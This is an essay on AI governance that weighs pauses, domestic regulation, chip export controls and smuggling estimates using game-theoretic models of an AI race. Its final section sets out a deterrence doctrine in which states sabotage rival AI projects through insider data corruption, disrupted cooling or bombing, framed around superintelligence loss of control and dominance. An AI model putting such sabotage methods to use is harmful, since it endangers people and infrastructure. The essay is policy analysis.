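Some evidence suggests that Chinese labs can advance independently of American ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on an existing model, and Moonshot attributed the gains to substantially more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes how Chinese labs have reorganised around scarce compute and have engineers adapt models to domestic chips. They can't copy much of that work from American companies. They also reportedly buy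 about $500 million of training data a year from American data-labelling firms. That supply would continue if the leading labs stopped, so in Gan's model it belongs with the follower's own research.

Evidence of how well followers do where copying is difficult would also help. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training models continuously on feedback from their users, which rivals can't download. If followers fell behind on skills learned this way but kept up on others, that would suggest they had been copying those other skills.

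However, a follower that starts by copying the leaders may later make progress without them. In Gan's fuller model, better AI makes the follower's own research more productive, and by the end of the takeoff period the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. A follower that downloads, distils or steals an AI model that is good at AI research can use it to develop better models itself. So the further the leaders advance before they stop, the less a follower needs them afterwards.

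## One country regulates its own developers

A government can make every developer in its country slow down at the same time, which no company can do. In Gan's model of three competing labs, each lab is much more willing to slow down under a common rule, because it doesn't fall behind the other two. But a national law doesn't bind foreign developers, and most of the debate about regulating AI concerns them.

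### What a law can limit

A regulatory brake is a legal limit that a public authority can enforce and that slows how quickly a country's developers make AI more capable. Many AI laws do not meet this definition.

| Legal power | What developers must do | Effect on the speed of development |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Tell the government what they are building and how they test it | Almost none |
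| Approval before release | Show that a model is safe before selling or publishing it | Indirect, mainly through lost revenue |
| Power to stop training | Halt a training run when the regulator orders it | Direct, all or nothing |
| Limit on the rate of progress | Keep research or capability growth below a ceiling | Direct and adjustable |

A company waiting for approval to release a model can still use it internally to build the next one. In the meantime, it earns less and so has less money for chips, and outsiders can't distil the unreleased model. But the chips that would have served customers are free for research, so a slow approval process might even speed up development for a while.

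The effect of a regulator's power to stop training depends on what counts as training. If the regulator could halt only large training runs, it might gain as little time as Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining did, because a company's other research would continue.

To enforce a limit on the rate of progress, a regulator needs something to measure. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace varied widely with the method of analysis, and a company could easily dispute a fine based on such an imprecise number. The share of compute used for research would be easier to audit, though better software would gradually let a company do more with the same share.

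Reporting duties slow nothing by themselves, but a regulator can't stop a training run it has never heard of.

### Three American proposals and a European law

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Blocking a finished model keeps it off the market, but the power to block models slows development only if it also covers those still in training.

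Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so apart from the power to block, it would mostly give the government information. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This requirement could keep a dangerous model from the public, but the company could still use it for research unless the regulator's powers also covered internal use.

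The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the only one of the three that would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would slow development directly, but only once an official set a limit. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, an arrangement similar to one Anthropic has offered voluntarily, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

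Liability could also slow companies down. A racing lab ignores most of the harm it might do to others, and the prospect of paying for that harm would give it a reason to be more careful. The incentive is weakest for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations does. The developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, and can ask them to restrict or withdraw a model.

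However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it mainly requires reporting and sets conditions on sales. A company that found the conditions too strict could avoid selling in Europe and keep training. The Act applies to both American and Chinese developers but has little direct effect on how fast they work. The SAFE AI draft could affect speed directly, but it would give an American regulator no practical way to limit training in a Chinese data centre.

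### The competition objection

In 2023, a month after Elon Musk and others called for a pause, technology experts told a Senate subcommittee that halting American development would only give China more power, Fox News reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same argument in September 2026. He said that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Put as premises, the objection is:

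1. A country that restrains its developers loses its lead.
2. Its rival will not stop.
3. A rival's lead is worse than the risk that restraint avoids.
4. So the country should not restrain its developers.

The first premise depends on how much the leader slows and on how the follower makes progress. Take again the follower that is 100 points behind, gains 3.4 points a month from its own research and copies about 13 percent of the remaining gap each month. By Gan's formula, the gap moves towards a resting level:

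resting gap = (leader's monthly progress − 3.4) ÷ 0.13

If the leader slows from 16.7 points a month to 10, the gap shrinks to about 50 points and stays there. If the leader slows to 2 points a month, the follower overtakes it after about 18 months. So a leader can slow down a lot and keep its lead, as long as it still moves faster than the follower could on its own.

In Gan's fuller model, the leader stays ahead if it spends at least 0.86 percent of its compute on capability research, compared with 50 percent in a race. This share is low because the follower's research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed, and because research speed grows with the square root of compute. But if the leader then had to stop, a follower 50 points behind would catch up in about eight months, instead of the twelve it would need with a larger gap.

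The objection is much stronger if the follower doesn't copy the leader. If the follower made all 16.7 points a month through its own research, a leader that slowed to 10 points a month would lose its lead in 15 months.

The second premise is partly about China's intentions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see in China neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They warn that the United States could provoke China into a race by insisting that one is under way.

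There is some evidence that China is racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan in September 2025 to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. But the objection doesn't depend on China racing, because a follower that continues at its usual pace can overtake a leader that stops for long enough.

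China might stop if the United States did. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts had little hope of this ahead of the two presidents' talks in September. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) concluded that nobody should rely on the two leaders or rule them out. Chinese experts told Qi that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China, which suggests that Beijing may not see an American call for restraint as restraint.

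Distrust would matter less if each country could see what the other was doing. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for putting human auditors inside both countries' labs, where they could easily spot forbidden training runs. If that is right, Congress could write a law whose limits tighten or lapse depending on what inspectors find in China. The law would then be the American side of an agreement, and would no longer leave the United States exposed if China did not slow down.

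The third premise compares two bad outcomes. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives an example in which the probability of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes to superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the rival is sure to rush, rushing makes you safer and lets you win the race. But if the rival goes slowly, rushing raises the risk from 10 percent to 50 percent.

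To see how bad a rival's victory would have to be to justify rushing, suppose extinction is worth 0, a surviving world led by your country is worth 1, and one led by the rival is worth *v*. Suppose also that if both countries go slowly and the world survives, the result is worth halfway between 1 and *v*. Going slowly is then worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2 and rushing alone is worth 0.5, so going slowly is better if *v* is more than about 0.11. On these figures, even someone who thinks a world led by the rival would be worth only a fifth as much as one led by their own country should prefer to go slowly if the rival does. The third premise therefore gives little reason to rush unless the second also holds.

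Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the essay and works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, thinks people worried about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that restraint could help an authoritarian country gain permanent dominance. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home too. They add that racing has dangers besides loss of control, since the United States might lose anyway, and a country that sees its rival nearing a decisive advantage might start a war to prevent it.

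### A one-year pause by the leader

Gan also estimates how much a leading country would reduce the danger to the world by pausing alone. The leader starts six months ahead, and its own development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The follower races throughout and learns about safety half as fast.

If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 percent. If the leader stops capability research for twelve months but continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. If both countries pause for twelve months, it falls to 27 percent. The leader can therefore achieve 51 of the 53 percentage points of reduction even if its rival doesn't pause.

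A single lab did far worse in Gan's other model, where nearly stopping achieved less than a third of what a common rule would. The results differ because the three labs were equals, whereas one country leads the other. The leader accounts for 67 of the 80 points of risk in the race between countries, and the follower for 13. During the pause, the follower is still catching up to the level where the leader stopped, and most of the danger lies above that level. The leader then restarts with an extra year of safety research and finishes first.

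The leader can pause for at most 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If better security halved the rate at which the follower copies the leader's work, the leader could pause for about 15 months, and the risk would fall to 18 percent. A domestic law that combined a pause with strict security rules would therefore reduce the risk considerably more than a pause alone.

The results also assume a fairly short takeoff period of 18 months. When Gan doubles it to 36 months, the leader's best single pause still leaves a 49 percent risk, compared with 87 percent in a race.

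A much larger assumption is that the danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes, perhaps because that country uses its AI to prevent a catastrophe in the other. Without that intervention, the follower still develops the same dangerous systems, with weaker safety research. If Gan lets the danger continue until both countries finish, the risk is 99 percent in a race and 94 percent after the leader's one-year pause. Even a two-year pause by both countries leaves a risk of 79 percent, compared with 7 percent if the danger ends when the first country finishes.

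So a pause achieves the 29 percent if the leader can afterwards protect the world from its rival's AI. That is a demanding condition for a domestic regulation to meet, and an intervention strong enough to meet it could itself cause a war.

Sharing safety research is a less drastic way to reduce the follower's danger. If the danger continues until both finish but the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the one-year pause leaves a risk of 47 percent instead of 94 percent. The leader has good reason to share, since a catastrophe in the follower's country would harm it too. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

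### Domestic rules that raise the world's risk

Some rules make the leader's own development safer but the world more dangerous. Gan tests several while the follower races, with these results:

| Rule in the leading country | Risk if danger ends with the first arrival | Risk if danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80% | 99% |
| Twelve-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
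| Twelve-month pause with all compute serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute on research, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% on research, 25% on safety | 67% | 67% |
| 25% on safety, research unchanged | 57% | 99% |
| Researchers must use older models | 87% | 97% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

The ceiling slows development just enough to keep the monthly risk below a set level and moves the spare compute into safety research. It would lower the overall risk from 75 percent to 65 if there were no foreign rival, but with one it raises the risk from 80 percent to 97.

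The monthly risk is highest near the end of the takeoff period, so the ceiling slows the leader most then, and the follower catches up when both countries have their most dangerous systems. The follower's contribution to the risk rises from 13 points to 47. Requiring researchers to use older models does similar harm for the same reason. Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research is a mild version of that rule.

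Fixed shares of compute work better because they spread the delay over the whole period. But slowing down more is not always safer. Cutting the research share from 5 percent to 0.85 percent stretches the takeoff to 47 months, during which the follower's own development becomes the main danger. The extra delay helps only if the danger lasts until both countries finish.

Requiring more safety research lowers the risk from 80 percent to 57 percent if the first arrival ends the danger. The rule doesn't slow the leader, because the research uses compute that would otherwise serve customers, so a country afraid of losing its lead could adopt it.

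The common rule that worked so well for three domestic labs is also much less effective when there is a foreign rival. Holding research to 0.06 percent of compute would let the rival overtake after about 14 months. If safety research stays at 5 percent of compute, the best constant share that keeps the lead is 2.5 percent, which leaves a 57 percent risk.

Gan reports only one setting for the ceiling and one for the rule about older models, and the follower never changes its behaviour, so the exact ranking may not hold in practice. But the point about timing matters for any law like the SAFE AI draft. A regulator that waits for clear signs of danger before limiting growth would slow the leader at the stage where, based on these figures, delay seems to do the most harm.

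### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

In Gan's model, the follower races no matter what the leader does. Roussel and colleagues instead let both countries choose, and ask when self-interest alone would lead them to stop racing. Each country either races or pauses to make its AI safe. If a country races and wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A country that pauses can still win later, so the game describes a temporary moratorium rather than a permanent ban.

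Three quantities matter besides the size of the lead:

- *W*, the winner's advantage, is how much worse it is to lose than to win. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing.
- *C* is the cost of losing control of AI, measured against the value of winning safely. If *C* is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- *σ* is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. If it is high, being ahead or moving faster does less to decide the winner.

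Let *L* be a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let *B* = 0.15/*σ* measure how much racing helps against a rival that pauses. The country prefers to pause if its rival pauses when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*))*L* − 1

and prefers to pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*B* − 1)*L* − 1

For two equally matched countries, where *L* is one half, the formulas give these thresholds for *C*:

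| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 percent, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both countries race if they think the harm from losing control would be less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each does what it expects the other to do, so a credible promise to pause could be enough to stop the race. Greater uncertainty and a smaller winner's advantage both make a pause easier, since there is less to gain from hurrying.

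When one country is well ahead, it may want to pause alone. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice, with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does better by pausing, even though the follower still races and its chance of winning rises from 12 percent to 38 percent.

A government that believes losing control of AI would mean extinction would presumably put *C* far above nine, and should then stop even if its rival doesn't. Anyone who accepts this model but still rejects a moratorium must think a catastrophe would be less severe than that, or that racing has much less than a 15 percent chance of causing one. The competition objection is therefore partly a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

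Governments' beliefs about the risk of losing control matter more here than whether those beliefs are true. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. This is fairly weak evidence about the present American government. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

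### Approval by a neutral regulator

Carlsmith's case for restraint starts from the fact that safety research takes time. If each generation of AI needs a certain amount of safety work, and developers build the next one before finishing that work, they fail to make AI safe. He thinks opponents of restraint who accept that this could happen are in effect planning to die in the cases where survival requires slowing down.

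He would require each company to submit a safety case, a documented argument that its next step is safe, and wait for a neutral regulator to certify it before proceeding. He compares this to aviation, where a government agency certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. Companies could keep competing and keep their methods secret, and no single project would control all advanced AI. Unlike the MONITOR Act, this scheme would directly affect the pace of development, because companies would need approval to develop systems as well as to release them.

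Carlsmith accepts that people will die during a delay whom a safe superintelligence might have saved, and that other disasters, such as engineered pandemics, could strike in the meantime. He puts these background risks at about 0.75 percent a year for an individual and 0.1 percent for civilisation. A pause is then worthwhile if each year of it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Gan's one-year pause easily meets this threshold, since it lowers the risk by five percentage points even if the danger lasts until both countries finish.

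His main doubt about whether restraint would work is that algorithms are much harder to police than chips. He cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would reach the leader's level in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects progress to slow during a pause, but AI's help with research could speed it up.

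Joe Carlsmith thinks the law could restrain AI developers within one country. Governments already ban some research on dangerous viruses and chemical weapons, and serious enforcement deters most people. Secret work abroad would be harder to stop, and the surveillance needed to rule it out completely might be as frightening as the AI. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also warns that a badly designed rule could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

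Even a well-designed scheme needs a government willing and able to run it. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, warn that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, notes that AI spending may account for as much as 2.5 percent of US economic output next year, so any decision that hurts the leading companies would probably hurt the whole economy. A law could give each company the assurance Martin thinks it wants, that the others won't take advantage if it slows down, but the government would still risk harming the economy.

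### Whom the rules protect

Critics often say that large companies ask for regulation because it protects them from smaller ones. It could do so by burdening newcomers more, since a safety case costs about the same to prepare whether a company has a thousand customers or a billion. A law that held every company to the same rate of progress would also preserve their current ranking.

Lawmakers could avoid much of this by capping how advanced any company's AI can be, rather than how fast each company can progress. Companies behind the frontier could then advance freely until they reached the cap, and the leader would lose its advantage without the frontier moving. But more companies would be level when the regulator raised the cap, which is when a small head start matters most.

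Even if a rule does protect incumbents, it might also slow the race. Suppose a costly rule drove one of the three labs in Gan's domestic model out of business, and the prize for winning stayed at three times the value of a lab without it. Each remaining lab would accept a month's delay if the same delay by both cut the danger by 5 percent, instead of the 8.3 percent it takes with three labs. The rule would also leave more power in fewer hands.

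Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying behind the story of a race with China comes from the technology industry, which has a commercial interest in lighter regulation. A company that expects to overtake the leader can gain from having no rule, but self-interest can also favor regulation, because the leader can gain from a rule that slows everyone.

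## One power restrains the others through chips or threats

A country that slows its own developers has less reason to worry about being overtaken if it can slow its rivals too. In the earlier example of two blocs, no cut in A's own responses could restrain the race when each step in B led to 1.2 more steps in B. If A could lower that figure to 0.9, cutting its own responses by 66 percent would be enough.

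A country might slow its rivals by denying them advanced chips or by threatening to disable their AI projects. Neither measure restrains the race if that country keeps racing and can sustain the race alone, as A could in the example. The United States has kept racing while using export controls on chips to preserve its lead over China.

### Who makes AI chips

In a leading AI chip, logic dies do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside them supply data at the speed they need. The American company Nvidia is the main designer of these chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the logic dies, and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea are among the few suppliers of the memory. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes these machines, and they cost over $100 million each, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export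 Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

Production of the best chips would stop if either TSMC or ASML withdrew, much as any one of Fermi's cadmium strips could shut down his pile. But Washington doesn't control both companies the way Fermi's team controlled the strips, so it has to persuade other governments. In 2018 it began pressing the Dutch to keep ASML's ultraviolet machines from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Japan and the Netherlands later adopted controls similar to the American ones. Withholding chips therefore takes an alliance, and the controls weaken if a member leaves.

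The chips themselves are also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A rule that limited chip purchases worldwide, including in the United States, would cover most of the race. No government has proposed using the supply chain to impose such a rule.

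Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI chips are now about as strategically important as uranium was in the nuclear era. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to reactor fuel because developers need them and few suppliers can provide them. But unlike reactor fuel, which is used up, chips keep working after deliveries stop. An export ban therefore limits how fast a rival's compute grows but doesn't remove the chips it already has.

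### How much fewer chips slow research

In Gan's models, the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every year. If a restriction divides research compute by *c* at the start of an 18-month takeoff period, the new length in months, *T*, satisfies

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √*c* × (2^1.5 − 1)

Gan reports that halving the research share lengthens the takeoff period to about 22 months. The other results in the table are illustrations calculated from the same equation. The last column shows the results if pace is proportional to research compute instead of to its square root.

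| Restriction at the start | Months, square root | Months, proportional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 18 |
| Research compute halved | 22 | 23 |
| Research compute cut tenfold | 33 | 37 |
| Stock of chips frozen | 32 | 61 |
| Cut tenfold, then frozen | 100 | 606 |

Cutting the chip stock tenfold has surprisingly little effect. With square-root returns, research starts about a third as fast as before, and the lost compute comes back within 20 months if the stock keeps doubling. Freezing the stock delays the end of the race almost as much, even though it removes no chips. A government that wants a long delay should therefore care at least as much about new deliveries as about existing data centres. It would also have to act early, because with square-root returns a freeze imposed in month 12 adds only about one month.

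It isn't obvious which column is closer to the truth. When AI does the research, chips run both the researchers and their experiments, so in Greenblatt's model, where the exponents on labour and compute add up to 1, a tenth of the chips would mean a tenth of the pace. A square root makes more sense if extra researchers and experiments increasingly duplicate one another's work. The choice hardly changes the effect of a simple cut, but the delay from a freeze is 14 months in one column and 43 in the other.

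### Four years of export controls

The United States first aimed its chip controls directly at AI in October 2022, when it restricted China's access to advanced chips and the tools for making them. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell there. DeepSeek used one of these, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The Commerce Department tightened the limits in October 2023, and the next month it began requiring licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. That requirement was still fully in force in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

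Since then the policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide framework for chip exports that also controlled, for the first time, exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). In April the administration had also begun requiring licences for the H20, another Nvidia chip made for China. It lifted the restriction in July, and Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

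In December 2025 President Trump's administration announced that it would approve sales to China of the H200, the most powerful AI chip ever cleared for sale there (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Exporters must certify that the sales won't delay chips for American customers, and that China will receive no more than half as many of a product as American customers do. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips.

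Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and the bureau had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US government lists as Chinese military companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out that the records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show that any of the chips arrived. If all the approved chips arrived, and each matched Nvidia's H100 of 2022, they would add about as much compute as Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce in 2026.

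Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also legally use advanced chips they weren't allowed to buy by renting them in foreign data centres. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that a new rule closed this loophole. The rule also requires licences for advanced chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain licences. It is too early to tell whether the rule works.

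### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the combined computing power of about 660,000 H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's compute. The estimate combines two approaches. One starts from chips that, according to indictments and news reports, went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each seems to sell.

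The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter is. In the largest known case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a company that sent servers on to China. Trade records also look suspicious. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

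Smuggled and rented chips make China's compute hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts smuggled and rented chips and estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That is 14 percent of a world total of 20 million. Smuggling and renting on this scale have clearly weakened export controls, but China still has a small fraction of the world's compute.

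### The effect on Chinese developers

The controls have hurt China's chip factories most. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC, without them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

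The effect on Chinese models is harder to find. In mid-2025 AI Frontiers concluded that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in model quality, but might have made it harder to serve many users. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1, presumably because it lacked chips. Yet up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may have been unused, many in badly run data centres.

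A year later, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Within days, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Early assessments rated it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but below the best American models, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. In April, the US government's testing centre had estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that Kimi K3 might have closed much of that gap.

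A steady lag of only a few months wouldn't show that the controls had failed, because a follower that mostly copies the leader needs few chips to stay close. Its chip shortage would become visible only if the leader stopped.

The follower in the earlier example takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops. If chip controls cut the follower's research compute to a tenth, its own research would produce about 1.1 points a month instead of 3.4. By Gan's formula, it would then need about 19 or 20 months to catch up, assuming it could still copy as easily. A leader could also slow to just above 1.1 points a month without ever losing its lead. So chip controls might be most useful as a supplement to the leader's own restraint, though the American controls have not served that purpose so far.

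Chinese labs also have fewer chips because they have less money. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that their shortage of compute was due to limited capital as well as export controls. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was chip bans and had never been money. The lags therefore reflect both causes, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects.

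### Falling costs

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, having a tenth of the compute delays a given level of performance by only about 11 months. A fixed limit on compute would soon have little effect, because after two years the same compute would achieve what once required 169 times as much.

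That figure describes the cost of using models. The cost of training them seems to fall more slowly. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. At that rate, a regulator who set a training limit of 10²⁵ operations would have to lower it to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.25 × 10²⁴ after two to keep excluding the same capabilities. The regulator could do this for a while, but the limit would eventually apply to machines that many ordinary businesses own.

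Falling costs matter less if the aim is to keep a rival behind, because better methods also help the leader and don't change the rival's share of compute. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would still have a tenth. So the objection is much stronger against a permanent ban on some capability than against a temporary limit on the race.

Limits on compute might also slow the discovery of methods that use less of it, because researchers need chips to test ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines which past techniques researchers could still have discovered if regulators had capped training runs. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow this progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. The paper provides good evidence that many useful ideas don't need enormous experiments.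 Its evidence about speed is weaker, because a lab with fewer chips may find the same ideas but can test fewer of them each month.

### Chinese chips

Export controls give China a reason to make its own chips. Abiri argues that Chinese firms responded by stockpiling chips, renting them through the cloud and speeding up domestic innovation. He cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which the affected firms spent more on research and filed more patents. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards over 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Fortune (2026) reported that the food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese processors.

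But more patents don't necessarily mean more chips. Epoch AI expects memory to be Huawei's main bottleneck for now. If the company used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's own supply that year, it would reach about 11 percent. China is also unlikely to build its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, so its chips will probably remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until then.

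On this evidence, domestic production won't defeat the controls this decade. The controls would be less secure over a longer period, because a country that expects others to withhold chips indefinitely has a strong reason to pay for its own supply, even an inefficient one. Beijing's restrictions on the H20 suggest that it may already be accepting fewer chips to help its own industry, though it could have had other motives.

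China could also make better use of the compute it has. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that what matters is how much compute a single project has. It estimates that Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. If China pooled the roughly 10 percent it has received since 2022, it could run a project as large as OpenAI's. That would take more central direction than Chinese companies, which compete with one another, have shown so far.

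### Chips compared with fissile material

AI chips are much harder to control than fissile material. Legitimate buyers acquire millions of them a year, and a user can run them from another continent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume governments can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through other countries, and stop restricted users from renting compute or combining many weaker chips. The controls provide none of these abilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose better tracking, including built-in software features that report a chip's location.

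Chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect, though, because small leaks do less harm. A few kilograms of stolen plutonium can make a bomb, but a few thousand stolen chips aren't enough for a frontier lab. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a developer with 1 percent of the leader's compute does research at a tenth of the leader's pace. If it grows in proportion to compute, the pace is a hundredth of the leader's. So a chip control can still slow other developers substantially if some chips leak, provided that someone notices when the leaks grow.

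### The threat of sabotage

A country without control of the chip supply could still threaten to wreck its rivals' projects. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang believe this threat already exists. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

They argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival loses control, everyone may die, and if it keeps control, it may dominate everyone else. A threatened state would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait. It could bribe an insider to corrupt the training data, disrupt a data centre's cooling, or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Since every state can foresee this, none should dare to bid openly for dominance.

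The result "may be a stalemate that postpones the emergence of superintelligence", in their words, though they don't mean it to last for decades. It doesn't depend on trust, which they see as the flaw in a voluntary moratorium, since military powers want the capabilities it would forbid. The threat is meant to deter even a government that thinks racing is a good idea. But it can restrain the race only if rivals can see a dangerous project, damage it badly enough, agree on what counts as dangerous, and stop the conflict from spreading.

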